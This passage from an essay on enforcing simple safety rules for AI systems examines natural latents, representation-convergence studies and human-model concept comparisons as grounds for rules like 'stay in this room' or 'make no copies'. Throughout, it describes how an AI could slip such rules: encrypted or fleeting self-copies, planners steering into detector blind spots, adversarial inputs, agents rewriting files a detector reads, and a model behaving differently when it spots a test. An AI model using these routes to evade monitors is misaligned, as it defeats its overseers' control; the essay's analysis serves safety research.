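The number of harmless actions this forbids depends on how many features the detector watches. Suppose that in normal, harmless work each feature falls outside its approved range 1% of the time, independently of the others. A filter that blocks an action when any feature is out of range blocks a share 1 − 0.99ᵏ of harmless actions, where k is the number of features:

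| Features watched | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% |

Real features are correlated, so the true figures would usually be lower, but the engineers will still have to drop some features or widen some ranges. To do that sensibly, they need an idea of which differences matter, such as those in radio traffic but not carpet colour. This is the "some but not all" that Armstrong described: it requires far less than a full account of human values, and people who disagree about politics or religion could probably agree on most of it.

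People can also decide the blocked cases one by one. If the filter refers 80 unclear plans a day to an operator who needs five minutes for each, the reviews take nearly seven hours, and a tired operator may start to approve everything. But each careful decision enlarges the approved set, much as in the iteration argument, except that someone who knows the rule's purpose supplies the new label.

Blocking an action can also cause harm. If none of the approved examples contained smoke, a robot that stops whenever it meets something unfamiliar could halt in front of the door during a fire.

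## When two models are guaranteed to share a concept

If a system that learned only to predict its surroundings ended up with roughly human concepts, people would have to supply fewer labels and rulings. Engineers would still have to find the system's concept of a room, for example, but they wouldn't have to teach it one.

The natural abstraction hypothesis offers this hope. John Wentworth, who also described the pointers problem, has developed it since 2020. He starts from the observation that most details of a thing make no difference far away. A spinning gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but someone across the workshop needs to know only how fast it turns. A summary of what matters at a distance can therefore be very short. In *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth says that most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that a wide range of cognitive architectures arrive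 at roughly the same ones.

Few people deny that short summaries exist, since science could hardly work without them. The claims that human words refer to them and that very different minds would settle on the same ones are more controversial. A value-neutral rule requires both claims to be true only for the words it contains.

Wentworth's early results concerned extreme distances. His *telephone theorem* describes information passing down an endless chain, as in the children's game. In the limit, each piece of information is either passed on perfectly or lost completely. But people use most concepts at ordinary distances. A gear's speed, for example, matters nearby, but in another galaxy it is as irrelevant as the jitter of the gear's atoms. The later theory relies instead on the fact that you can work out the gear's speed from any small patch of its metal.

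### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a model of the same surroundings. The two models make identical predictions about a pair of observations, X₁ and X₂, but their latent variables may be completely different. The theorem concerns when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever one Bob uses.

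They need two definitions. A latent Λ *mediates* between the observations if, once you know Λ, neither observation gives you any further information about the other:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

A latent is *redundant* if you can work it out from either observation alone, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. A *natural latent* is redundant and also mediates between the observations.

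An informal essay with the same main title, *Natural Latents*, illustrates this with an art project. Alice draws random green and purple lines and sends only the green ones to Bob, who adds random purple lines of his own. The green lines are a natural latent because you can see them in either picture, and once you know them, seeing Alice's purple lines doesn't help you predict Bob's.

Temperature is the standard scientific example. When a gas in a closed container is at equilibrium, a good measurement in either of two small, well-separated regions gives the temperature of both. Once you know the temperature, the exact motions of the molecules in one region are almost no help in predicting the motions in the other, because molecular collisions are chaotic.

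Other latents of the same gas meet only one condition. A full list of every molecule's position and speed mediates, but it can't be worked out from one region. The fact that the gas is or isn't above 20°C is redundant, but it doesn't mediate, because the regions also share how far they are above or below 20°C.

### The theorem and its proof

The central result is that if Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and Λ′ is redundant, then Λ′ is a function of Λ.

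This is because, for any fixed value of Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both equal Λ′, so they always match. Two independent quantities can always match only if neither varies, since otherwise they would sometimes differ. So for each value of Λ, there is only one possible value of Λ′.

Real examples meet the conditions only approximately. Let H(Λ′ | Λ) be the uncertainty about Λ′, in bits, that remains once you know Λ. If the observations still share ε₀ bits of information after you know Λ, and leave ε₁ and ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Λ′, then

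H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε₀ + ε₁ + ε₂.

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times, notes the median (in effect, whether most flips were heads), then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, because the flips are independent once you know it. The first median is nearly redundant, since the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it on average. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. The sharper formula above gives 0.058 bits, because the first batch determines its own median exactly.

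Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair. About 6% of the coins have a bias within about 0.03 of one half, and for these either median is possible.

### What this guarantees about translation

Suppose Alice's latent is natural and Bob's mediates between the same observations. Alice's latent is redundant, so by the theorem Bob's determines it. Alice can conclude this without knowing anything else about how Bob's model works. If Bob's latent is also natural, each latent determines the other, and the two differ only in how the agents represent them.

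The converse is also true. If Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of whichever latent Bob uses, hers has to be redundant. Bob might use X₁ itself, which mediates trivially because once you know X₁ there is nothing left to learn about it from X₂. Alice's latent would then have to be a function of X₁. Bob might equally use X₂, so hers has to be a function of X₂ as well.

For a safety rule, Alice is the rule's author and Bob is the AI system. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* connects this to the pointers problem and describes the conditions as a tool for relating a network's model to a person's. If the author's concept is natural, there is a translation τ from the system's states to the author's.

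A rule needs even less than this, because its predicate is a yes-or-no fact, such as whether the gas is above 20°C, and the theorem covers any redundant fact, whether or not it mediates. Someone writing a rule can therefore test a word by asking whether two separate pieces of evidence would each be enough to show whether it applies.

### Copies and rooms

If two files X₁ and X₂ are identical, their shared contents Λ are an exact natural latent. You can recover Λ from either file, and once you know Λ, there is nothing left to learn about either. Any model that fully explains why the files match must contain Λ.

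If the copying is noisy, the result is only approximate. Suppose the original is a random string of a million bits, and each copy flips every bit independently with probability one in a million. The original still mediates exactly. One copy leaves about 21 bits of uncertainty about the original, because on average one bit has flipped and specifying which one takes about 20 bits. By the formula, any other mediator leaves at most about 43 bits of uncertainty about the original, out of a million.

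*Alfred Harwood's Shortform* gives a result that also applies to models that summarise the files in some other way. If you compute something from two observations and then look at only one of them, your uncertainty about what you computed is at most your uncertainty about the other observation. For these two copies, that limit is about 41 bits.

A natural latent may not exist. If the copies flip 10% of their bits, one copy leaves about 469,000 bits of uncertainty about the original, nearly half the total. The original still explains why the copies resemble each other, but neither copy is enough to reconstruct it. Heavy retraining might have a similar effect on a model's weights, and then two observers would not be guaranteed to share a concept of what the old and new versions have in common.

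Rounding is much less of a problem than noise. If X₁ is a model with 16-bit weights and X₂ is the 4-bit version made by rounding it in a fixed way, the 4-bit version is their exact natural latent. You can read it from X₂ or get it by rounding X₁. The finer detail in the 16-bit weights isn't shared, so a safety rule's author can rely on the concept "weights that round to this 4-bit file" but not on "these exact weights".

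However, the copying rule is about whether a copy *exists*, not about the contents of files. "A copy exists" isn't redundant across the system's home disk and the disk of a server abroad, because you can't tell from the home disk what is on the server. One commenter on the theory raised a similar puzzle about numbers. If three objects lie on the floor, you can't tell from any single object that there are three. A rule that allows at most two replicas has the same difficulty.

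The solution is to divide the evidence by time instead. Let X₁ be the foreign server's disk at noon and X₂ the same disk an hour later. If the weights stay there, anyone who knows what they look like can find them at either time. In Wentworth and Lorell's general version, the part of a system's state that lasts over some period is an approximate natural latent between the beginning and the end. This approach works well for a replica that stays on a server, but badly for one that runs for ten seconds and deletes itself.

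The room rule needs a similar choice. A photograph of a blank wall doesn't show where the door is, so the room's layout isn't redundant over single images. But if the robot has taken 1,000 pictures from all over the room, the odd-numbered ones are enough to reconstruct the walls and doorway, and so are the even-numbered ones. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations like this because the error in their bound grows with the number of observations.

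### "Itself", "authorised" and "leaving"

In a safety rule, "itself" could naturally refer to several things. All the servers that run a certain model share its weights. The messages an agent sends during one long task also share a goal and a history. The weights and the task are both good natural latents, but over different sets of observations. A capable system might well have both concepts, and the rule's author would still have to specify which one "itself" refers to.

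Whether "authorised" passes depends on what people have recorded. A signed approval stored in both the operator's log and the target machine is redundant. An operator's unspoken intention may have left only one trace, or none, though it could still be recoverable if it shapes a lot of what she does. A reader of Wentworth's exchange with Yudkowsky argued that systems that predict people well will represent human goals fairly explicitly, because treating people as pursuing goals makes them easier to predict. This is plausible for an operator's long-standing aims, but much less plausible for the answer she would have given to a question she never considered, such as whether to approve a third replica.

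"Leaving" is easy to determine when only the robot moves, because its wheel counts and its camera each give its position, and the layout gives the door's. But the door frame has an inner and an outer edge, perhaps 15 cm apart. "Past the inner edge" and "past the outer edge" are both redundant, so any adequate model determines both, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either as the meaning of "leaving".

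The robot that drives a second machine along the corridor by radio raises the same difficulty, with more at stake. Natural latents can guarantee that the system and the author share the facts a definition depends on, but someone still has to choose the definition.

### Separating one shared concept from another

A single natural latent also combines different kinds of shared information. For example, two batches of photographs of a hotel room share its layout, wallpaper and furniture. Sam Eisenstat's later theory, condensation, tries to separate these. *Condensation*, a review of the theory, describes its goals and methods as similar to Wentworth's. *Condensation and Relevance* explains that the name refers to sorting information into separate droplets, so that a typical question requires looking at only a few of them, whereas compression mixes all the information together.

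In Eisenstat's theory, every piece of information in a model has a label listing the observations it helps explain. The model's score for a group of observations is the sum of the information in each piece that helps explain any of them. This score can't be less than the information in the observations themselves. A model that reaches this minimum for every group is a perfect condensation.

Suppose two instances of an agent, A and B, have the same weights, which hold 1,000 bits in this miniature example. Each also has its own unrelated prompt of 200 bits. This table compares three ways of storing them:

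| How the model stores the information | Bits needed for A | Bits needed for B | Bits needed for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in one piece, each prompt in its own | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,400 |
| Everything in one piece | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| All of A in one piece, then whatever is new in B | 1,200 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Minimum possible | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,400 |

Only the first reaches the minimum every time. Eisenstat proves that two perfect condensations of the same observations must agree about each piece when it is taken together with all the pieces of wider scope. Here, both models would have to contain the weights as a separate item. This helps with the word "itself" because it gives a reason to expect the weights and the prompt to be distinct concepts in many different models, so the rule's author can name one of them. However, perfect condensation is as demanding as an exact natural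 latent, since every piece must be recoverable from any single observation it helps explain. The theorem for imperfect cases is weaker because information can leak between neighbouring pieces.

### What the two models must already agree on

The guarantee applies only if both models make the same predictions about the chosen observations. They may disagree about everything else, which makes the requirement easier to meet. But a system that has found an undetectable way to tamper with a camera will predict different images from the ones a person expects. So the theorem may not apply in the case where the author most needs a reliable translation.

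Wentworth and Lorell have also found that close agreement between two models doesn't always guarantee a shared concept. Suppose that under both models, a pair of outside disks is blank nearly all the time. The first model gives a one-in-a-billion chance that both disks hold the same random million-bit file, and the second gives a one-in-a-thousand chance. These predictions differ by less than 0.02 bits in either direction by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which de Blanc also used to compare models.

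In the second model, the shared file carries about 1,000 bits on average. The first model loses only 0.001 bits by leaving the file out, so that model may contain nothing that corresponds to the second model's concept. Unauthorised copies of an AI system fit this pattern because they are rare and contain a lot of information when they occur.

The models must also divide their observations in the same way. A 2023 review of Wentworth's programme gives the example of two particles that are always on the same side of a line. The position of either particle reveals which side they are on, so this fact is redundant. But if you describe the same situation by the particles' midpoint and the distance between them, only the midpoint reveals the side, so the fact is no longer redundant.

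Wentworth answered that the world comes with a strongly preferred division, because physical causes act locally and a creature's senses receive information from one place at a time. One reviewer doubted this, since physicists use midpoints and distances all the time. Wentworth's answer seems good enough for rooms, because both people and robots learn about them by looking from one place after another. It is less convincing for software, where one file may be stored in fragments on servers in several countries.

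### Information that nobody can extract

For anyone building a detector, the reviewers' most serious objection was that the theory measures information but not how hard that information is to use. Some mathematical functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Their output contains all the information in the input, but no computer could recover it.

The theorem applies to the copying rule even when the copy is encrypted. If a system encrypts a copy of its weights with a 256-bit key, only one key is likely to turn that copy back into a working model, so the encrypted file in principle determines the weights. By the theorem, the weights are then a natural latent over the original and the encrypted copy, even though in practice nobody without the key could tell the copy from random numbers.

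The proof of the converse raises a related difficulty because it allows Bob's latent to be X₁ itself, such as a batch of raw photographs. The guarantee then means only that somebody could work out the room's layout from the photographs, which the author already knew. It doesn't imply that a network has worked out the layout, or that the layout is easy to compute from the network's internal numbers. An engineer training a reporter still faces all the problems of choosing between a direct translator and a human simulator.

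Wentworth accepted the point about how models represent information, which he said had become his main subject, and agreed that the early theorems relied too heavily on infinite limits. The 2025 theorem largely fixes the second problem by including explicit error terms. But the theorem still measures everything in bits, so the objection about representation remains. The reviewers were also worried that no major experiments had tested the hypothesis after more than three years of work.

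Some of the supporting mathematics has been hard to get right, though the main theorem doesn't depend on it. In the forum version of *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell call their previous paper mediocre. It dealt with latents that observations determine only probabilistically, which gave a weaker guarantee with an awkward caveat. They then tried to prove that such latents stay approximately redundant under *resampling*, which replaces a latent with a fresh random draw based on the observations. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed that the proof was wrong. Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, gives a new proof using a different measure of error. This measure can't exceed one bit, so it penalises rare but extreme mistakes less heavily.

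A small error can matter a lot once a system starts to optimise, because the error terms are averages over the situations a model expects. Suppose a system's latent leaves 0.01 bits of uncertainty about whether the robot is in the room. That could mean a little doubt in every situation, or complete doubt in 1% of them and none in the others. Carol's coins resemble the second case. If a planner scores better when the robot leaves the room, it will tend to pick plans that lead to that 1% of situations, just as the parcel robot's planner picked the few bad plans its detector had missed.

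### How alien the concepts might be

Even a complete theory of natural latents wouldn't show how many human concepts are natural. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) thinks this question is the main source of his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky about the future of AI. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that an AI's thoughts are "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Wentworth expects natural abstraction to work for most human concepts and gives Yudkowsky perhaps a 10–20% chance of being basically right about this.

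Wentworth also considers the case where human concepts have no faithful translation into a powerful system's model. He argues that such a system couldn't robustly follow instructions, because nothing in it would correspond to what the words mean. A system with the goal of keeping humans around would keep whatever fitted its own concept of "humans", which might not include us. Interpretability research would find only loose correlations that break down in new situations. He thinks a 99% probability of doom would be reasonable in such a world. The instruction "Stay in this room" would fail along with instructions about values, unless people enforced it with something like a geofenced chip, which doesn't rely on the system's concepts.

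Yudkowsky's reply was milder than his earlier statement. He expects some overlap in concepts that serve only to predict the natural world, and wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons. He expects less overlap in concepts about what one can do with things, and the least in *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. For example, people class some things as easy to understand, but a system that doesn't experience effort may have no such category. It might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method solves them.

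This is fairly good news for neutral rules, because Yudkowsky's main examples of reflective concepts are human values and corrigibility (roughly, a system's willingness to let people correct it). The concepts of walls and doorways are much more like the concept of electrons. "Leaving" is partly about action, so two models are less likely to share it. "Itself" could be reflective in the strict sense, since what a system counts as part of itself may depend on how it represents its own workings. Whoever writes the rule can avoid this problem by naming a particular set of weights instead.

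"Authorised" is harder to classify. The discussion listed "marriage" as a concept that is not reflective, but a reader disagreed. After a Catholic annulment and a legal divorce, a priest may say that a couple were never married, while others say they were. Permission can be just as disputed when a company's policy, an engineer's message and a signed approval all conflict.

Yudkowsky guessed that more of the disagreement came from a separate worry. He doubts that machine learning can reliably make a system pursue what its builders intend, even if a good translation exists. Wentworth replied that he doesn't expect ordinary training to do that either, so they probably don't differ on this point. The worry matters less for a rule that a filter enforces from outside the system.

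Another participant argued that a system with completely alien concepts wouldn't be very dangerous at first. It couldn't understand human textbooks, so it would have to rediscover science by slow experiment, and it would be bad at manipulating people. This argument is reasonable for a system that shares no human concepts, but a different system could learn physics and computer security from books and still have only a rough idea of what an operator means by permission.

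Some critics reject the hypothesis more broadly. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that abstractions depend on the observer. In a related discussion, a sceptic pointed out that defenders don't count two particular systems' failure to share an abstraction as evidence against the hypothesis, and asked what would count. Another sceptic expects very powerful AI systems to converge on similar ways of modelling the world, but not on ours. If so, systems built by rival companies might agree with each other about what a copy is but disagree with the people who wrote the rule.

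## Whether today's models share human concepts

Most published experiments compare models with other models, and fewer compare models with people. Agreement between models suggests that the world, or at least the training data, pushes different learners towards the same concepts. However, AI systems could agree with each other about what a copy is and still disagree with people, which only a comparison with people would reveal. Such a comparison matters for safety rules because a person who writes "stay in this room" needs the system's concept of a room to match a human one.

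### Comparing models with other models

Much of the current work began with *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposed that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. A model turns each input into a list of numbers, its *representation*, and two inputs are neighbours if their lists are similar. Huh and colleagues compared models by checking how many neighbours they had in common, using Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image–caption pair, they found the ten images nearest to the image according to a vision model and the ten captions nearest to the caption according to a language model, then counted how many pairs were in both sets of ten.

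Better language models shared more neighbours with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 means poor agreement or strong agreement with some noise. They also compared 78 vision models and found that the ones that did well on a wide range of tasks resembled each other more than the weak ones did.

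They explain the convergence with an idealised learner that judges whether two observations, a and b, occurred close together in time. With enough data, its representation f satisfies

f(a) · f(b) = log [ P(a | b) / P(a) ] + c,

where c is a constant. So the similarity of two things depends on how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. If a word appears near "backup" twenty times as often as it does elsewhere, the logarithm is about 3. Provided that pictures and text both preserve all the information about each event, a learner that sees only pictures will arrive at the same similarities as one that sees only text.

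This explanation is less encouraging for the copying rule. An authorised backup and an unauthorised copy occur alongside much the same disks, file names and transfer commands. A learner of this kind would probably represent them as very similar, although the rule depends on the difference between them. The assumption about information also fails for most captions, since one like "A robot near a door" doesn't specify which side of the threshold the robot's wheels are on.

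Huh and colleagues mention that models may also converge because researchers often want to build systems that think like people. This convergence could happen even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

### How much of the agreement comes from the measure

Two networks can look similar by chance. A wide network uses more numbers for each input, which raises some similarity scores even between unrelated networks. A deep network has more layers, so researchers who report the best-matching pair of layers have more chances to find a good match. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct for both effects by shuffling the captions, so that each image has a random one, and computing the score again many times. If s is the real score and τ is a level that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, the corrected score is

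(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. For example, a raw score of 0.5 falls to about 0.17 if τ is 0.4.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before the correction, a measure that compares the whole pattern of similarities had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability. The correction reduced that correlation to 0.45. For a measure based on shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. If so, a concept could carry over from one model to another while a threshold such as "similar enough to the corridor" did not.

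Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. The original test used only 1,024 images, so a picture of a car might have had no other car to match. When Koepke and colleagues searched for neighbours among 15 million images and captions, the share of common neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, or about one shared neighbour for every 12 images. The vision model's nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make of car.

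Two vision models, or two language models, still shared 35% to 62% of their neighbours in the larger collections. The drop therefore seems to reflect a real difference between models of images and models of text. More detailed captions improved the match only up to about 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models, including recent ones, and found that among the strongest on reasoning benchmarks, better scores no longer came with a closer match to vision models.

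In *From Plato to Aristotle*, the most recent contribution to this dispute, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that the studies disagree partly because they require different amounts of agreement. Searching for ten neighbours among 15 million images is a much finer test than searching for ten among 1,024, so two models can pass one test and fail the other. They also think Gröger's correction may remove too much. For one family of language models, the correction turned a rising trend (a correlation of 0.68 with model size) into a falling one (−0.85), but when they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, it did not change the trend's direction. They consider it unsettled whether models are converging in their overall structure.

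*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) looks for agreement in a different structure, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. Shi and colleagues report that it finds models are converging on these links. But when they checked pairs of vision and language models, about 88% of the shared links joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so this measure adds little to the earlier ones.

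Some of the remaining disagreement is about what the scores mean. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence that representations align "already overwhelming", but says there is no consensus on what they are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that researchers may mistake a spurious correlation for shared content if they have no way to establish what a representation is *about*.

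For a safety rule, the finer tests are more relevant. An engineer writes "stay in this room" in words, but the robot has to apply it to camera images. If the two kinds of model agree only on broad categories, they may both separate rooms from car parks but differ on whether a doorway is part of the room. Many newer systems learn from images and text together, which may narrow this gap. Huh and colleagues found higher scores for vision models also trained on captions.

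### World models that learn the same environment

The proofs and filters for neutral rules depend on world models. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained such models in five simulated environments, including a maze and a space divided by a wall. Every model used the same kind of prediction network, but the vision network that turned images into its input varied between models and stayed fixed during training.

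Li and colleagues chose one successful model as a reference and measured how many neighbours the others shared with it. Models whose vision networks were transformers, the design behind most current language models, generally became more like the reference as they trained, but one with an older type of vision network, a ResNet, did not. Similarity usually dropped early in training and then often rose again, so the prediction networks hadn't just inherited this agreement from their vision networks. Li and colleagues also joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another through a small adapter, and several of the combined models could still plan with a limited loss of performance.

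In the space with a wall, the ResNet model succeeded in 30% of planning trials, compared with 90% for the reference model. In the maze, it succeeded in 76%, slightly more than the 72% to 74% of three models that closely resembled the reference. So a world model can predict well enough to get around a maze and still organise information differently from other models that do about as well. If engineers replaced one with another, they couldn't assume that a detector for "in this room" built for the old model would still work.

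### Translating between models without a dictionary

If two models organise the same concepts in the same way, it should be possible to match their representations by shape alone. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, tried this with models that turn short texts into lists of numbers. They gave their translator a million texts as represented by one model and a million others as represented by another, with no text in both sets.

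The translator converts each representation into a shared format and then into the second model's format. During training, another network learns to distinguish the translations from the second model's real representations, while the translator learns to make them indistinguishable. The translator is also trained to recover the original when it translates back, and to preserve which texts are similar to each other. Jha and colleagues then tested it on new texts like those in training, checking whether each translation was closer to the second model's representation of the same text than to its representations of 8,191 others. It was 82% to 100% of the time, depending on the pair of models.

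This is strong evidence that these text models share a detailed structure, since the translator had no matched examples to learn from. The translator could also be useful for safety rules. Once people had checked where "copy" applies in one model, engineers might use it to carry that region over to a new model without labelling everything again. But the method needs plenty of data. For one pair of models, the translator succeeded 81% of the time with 50,000 texts from the first model, and only 1% of the time with 10,000.

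It was also less reliable on unfamiliar material. Jha and colleagues trained the translators on questions and answers based on Wikipedia, then tried them on medical records:

| Translation | Average similarity to the correct representation | How often the closest record was the right one |
|---|---|---|
| GTE to Stella | 0.85 | 100% |
| GTE to E5 | 0.86 | 54% |
| Granite to GTE | 0.85 | 8% |
| GTR to E5 | 0.82 | 1% |

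The average similarities are almost the same, although the first translation always finds the right record and the last almost never does. This can happen because some models give all texts fairly similar representations, so even a poor translation is close to the right answer. On the Wikipedia material, a simpler method matched GTR's texts to E5's hardly better than chance but still had an average similarity of 0.83. GTE and Stella are easy to translate between because both derive from the same earlier language model and their representations of the Wikipedia texts match even without translation.

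### Comparing models with people

Huh and colleagues repeated an encouraging comparison with people, finding that language models trained only on text learn similarities between colours that closely match how people see them. A model can apparently learn that orange is closer to red than to blue without seeing a colour.

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger comparison in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, using an odd-one-out task. People chose which of three pictures didn't belong, and the researchers worked out from each vision model's representations which picture it would exclude. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Some sets contained very different things, some contained things from a single category, and others tested whether people and models could recognise the boundary between categories.

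| Type of comparison | How often people agreed with each other | Original models' agreement with people | After extra training on human-like judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very different things | 62% | 36–57% | 66–69% |
| Things in the same category | 66% | 46–63% | 59–63% |
| Category boundaries | 89% | 70–94% | Up to 93% |

One standard image classifier did hardly better than guessing when the things were very different. Its representations of lizards were close to those of some plants and fruit with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. A robot whose model grouped places in this way might treat a corridor as part of the room because the carpets matched. Two of Google's Gemini models, which handle both text and images, did about as well as the better vision models, or slightly better, but much worse than the models with extra training.

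For that training, Muttenthaler and colleagues first adjusted one model to imitate a fairly small set of human judgements, then used it to label many new picture sets for the other models. After training on these, the other models matched the majority's choice in sets of very different things more often than people agreed with each other. This suggests that the original models lacked part of how humans organise things but could learn it from modest teaching. It is less clear that they could have learned it just by predicting images.

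Some models scored above the human level on the category-boundary tests without extra training, which looks like the best evidence for neutral rules. But people agreed with each other 89% of the time on these sets, so most of them were probably clear cases. Testing whether a model treats cats and dogs as different categories doesn't show how it would treat a borderline case, such as a robot halfway through a doorway.

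Muttenthaler and colleagues also checked whether the models were uncertain about the same sets as people, using people's response times as a sign of doubt. For sets of very different things, the original models' uncertainty had little or no correlation with response times (between −0.01 and 0.18). Extra training raised the correlation to about 0.5. A safety filter that refers ambiguous cases to a person needs this kind of agreement, because it won't refer a case that people find ambiguous if the model is confident about it.

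### Concepts that a model can put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues, looks inside language models for concepts they are ready to express. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the paper's tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a model's internal activity affects what it eventually writes, averaged over many contexts. This shows which concepts the model is "poised to verbalize" at a given moment, even if it hasn't written them.

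Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) argues that these concepts form something like the "global workspace" that some theories of the brain propose. In those theories, the workspace holds a small set of contents available for report and deliberate reasoning, while most processing stays automatic. The paper compares the workspace's contents to a plan you can describe, and automatic processing to the adjustments your brain makes to your posture as you read.

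For the copying rule, such a tool might show an auditor that "copy" was active inside a model while it wrote an innocent-looking script. That would be useful evidence, but it wouldn't show that the model applies the word to the same cases as people do. For example, "backup" might be active instead when the model makes what an engineer would call an unauthorised copy. And if most processing happens outside the workspace, some of what leads to a copy may not be expressible in words.

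### Why average agreement is not enough

A study of similarity usually reports an average over ordinary cases. Let h(x) be a person's answer to whether the rule allows a situation x, and m(x) the model's. The average measures

P(m(x) = h(x)), for x drawn from ordinary situations.

A prohibition requires the stronger condition that the system cannot bring about any situation x where m(x) is "allowed" and h(x) is "forbidden". One such situation is enough to break the rule, even if it is rare in ordinary life.

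Suppose a robot's camera records 10,000 situations. In 9,900 of them the robot is plainly inside the room or far down the corridor, and in the other 100 it is near the doorway. If the model agrees with people about all the plain cases and half of the others, it agrees with them 99.5% of the time overall. But if the robot's job is to collect parcels at the door, it will spend much of its day near the doorway, where the model agrees with people only half the time.

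The rule changes what the robot does only near the boundary. A robot working in the middle of the floor wasn't about to leave, and one 20 metres down the corridor has already broken the rule. Average agreement is least informative about the cases near the boundary. If leaving also improves the planner's results, as it did for the parcel robot, the planner will search out the cases where the model is wrong.

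Most measures of similarity between models do not cover the boundaries of concepts. Two models could represent every position of the robot identically and score perfectly on all of these measures. But if a detector trained on one model places the boundary at the inner edge of the door frame and a detector trained on the other places it at the outer edge, they will still disagree about a robot on the threshold.

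The neighbour measure also does not detect some differences that matter near a boundary. Shi and colleagues point out that stretching all the distances in a model does not change which inputs are nearest to which, as long as the distances stay in the same order. A filter that stops the robot within a certain distance of the corridor would then stop it too early or too late, even though the lists of neighbours had not changed.

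Two systems can also behave the same way while working differently inside, and Koepke and colleagues cite 2025 research by Kumar and others as evidence of this. The model that predicted planetary orbits without a usable force law is a similar example.

### Adversarial examples

A network may agree with people on nearly every unaltered photograph and still misclassify *adversarial examples*, which are inputs that somebody has altered slightly to make the network give a wrong answer. For instance, a few small changes in brightness can make a classifier confidently label a photograph of a panda as a different animal, although a person sees no difference.

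A simplified detector shows how this can happen. Suppose it judges whether the robot is in the room by adding up 10,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, each multiplied by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. A photograph of the corridor scores 1 below the level needed for "in the room". If somebody changes every pixel by just 0.02, always in the direction that raises the score, the total rises by

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2,

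which is twice what they need. If the same small changes go in random directions, they mostly cancel out, and the score typically moves by only √10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.02. Engineers could therefore test the detector on millions of randomly altered photographs without finding the problem. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but over small changes they often behave much like one.

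An altered image that fools one network often fools others trained separately. This suggests that the networks share some features that people don't use, so convergence between models may not make them agree with people. It also makes a second network less useful as a check on the first.

Models can fail on unaltered photographs too. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested models on natural images that models tend to get wrong and people find easier. Extra training on human-like judgements improved every model's accuracy on these images, by up to 9.5 percentage points. So closer agreement with people on ordinary pictures carries over to some difficult ones, but the improvement is much too small to satisfy a rule that allows no violations.

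A robot that cannot alter its own camera images is harder to fool in this way, because somebody would have to put the right pattern in the corridor. A software agent has more control over a detector's input. A detector might look for copies by reading the agent's files, but the agent writes many of those files and can change much of their content without affecting how a copy runs.

### Testing "copy", "itself" and "simulated"

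None of these experiments tested the concepts that the two rules use. Li and colleagues came closest to the room rule with their maze and walled space, but they measured how similar the models were to each other, not where a room ends. The studies of images and text did not cover whether a compressed or retrained model is a copy, or what a system counts as part of itself.

There is a little more evidence about a system's idea of being inside a test. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 recognised real systems much more reliably when it had no attack to continue. A future questionnaire could therefore show that a model shares people's idea of "simulated" without revealing that the model applies the idea differently when a task depends on the answer.

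A better study would ask people and models to judge the same borderline cases. For the copying rule, these might include a 4-bit version of the model, a dormant backup on an outside server, a descendant retrained on medical records and a second agent running on the same weights. The human participants would need to see the rule's exact wording, because engineers who disagree about "copy" might agree about "weights derived from these by compression". If people still split evenly on a case, the rule's author would have to decide it before anyone could mark a model's answer right or wrong.

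The study should also report missed copies separately from false alarms, because a single agreement score doesn't distinguish them. To be 95% confident that a model misses fewer than 1% of retrained descendants, researchers would need about 300 independent examples with no misses, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is just under 0.05. They would then need to repeat the test while the model was doing a job it could finish sooner by making a copy.
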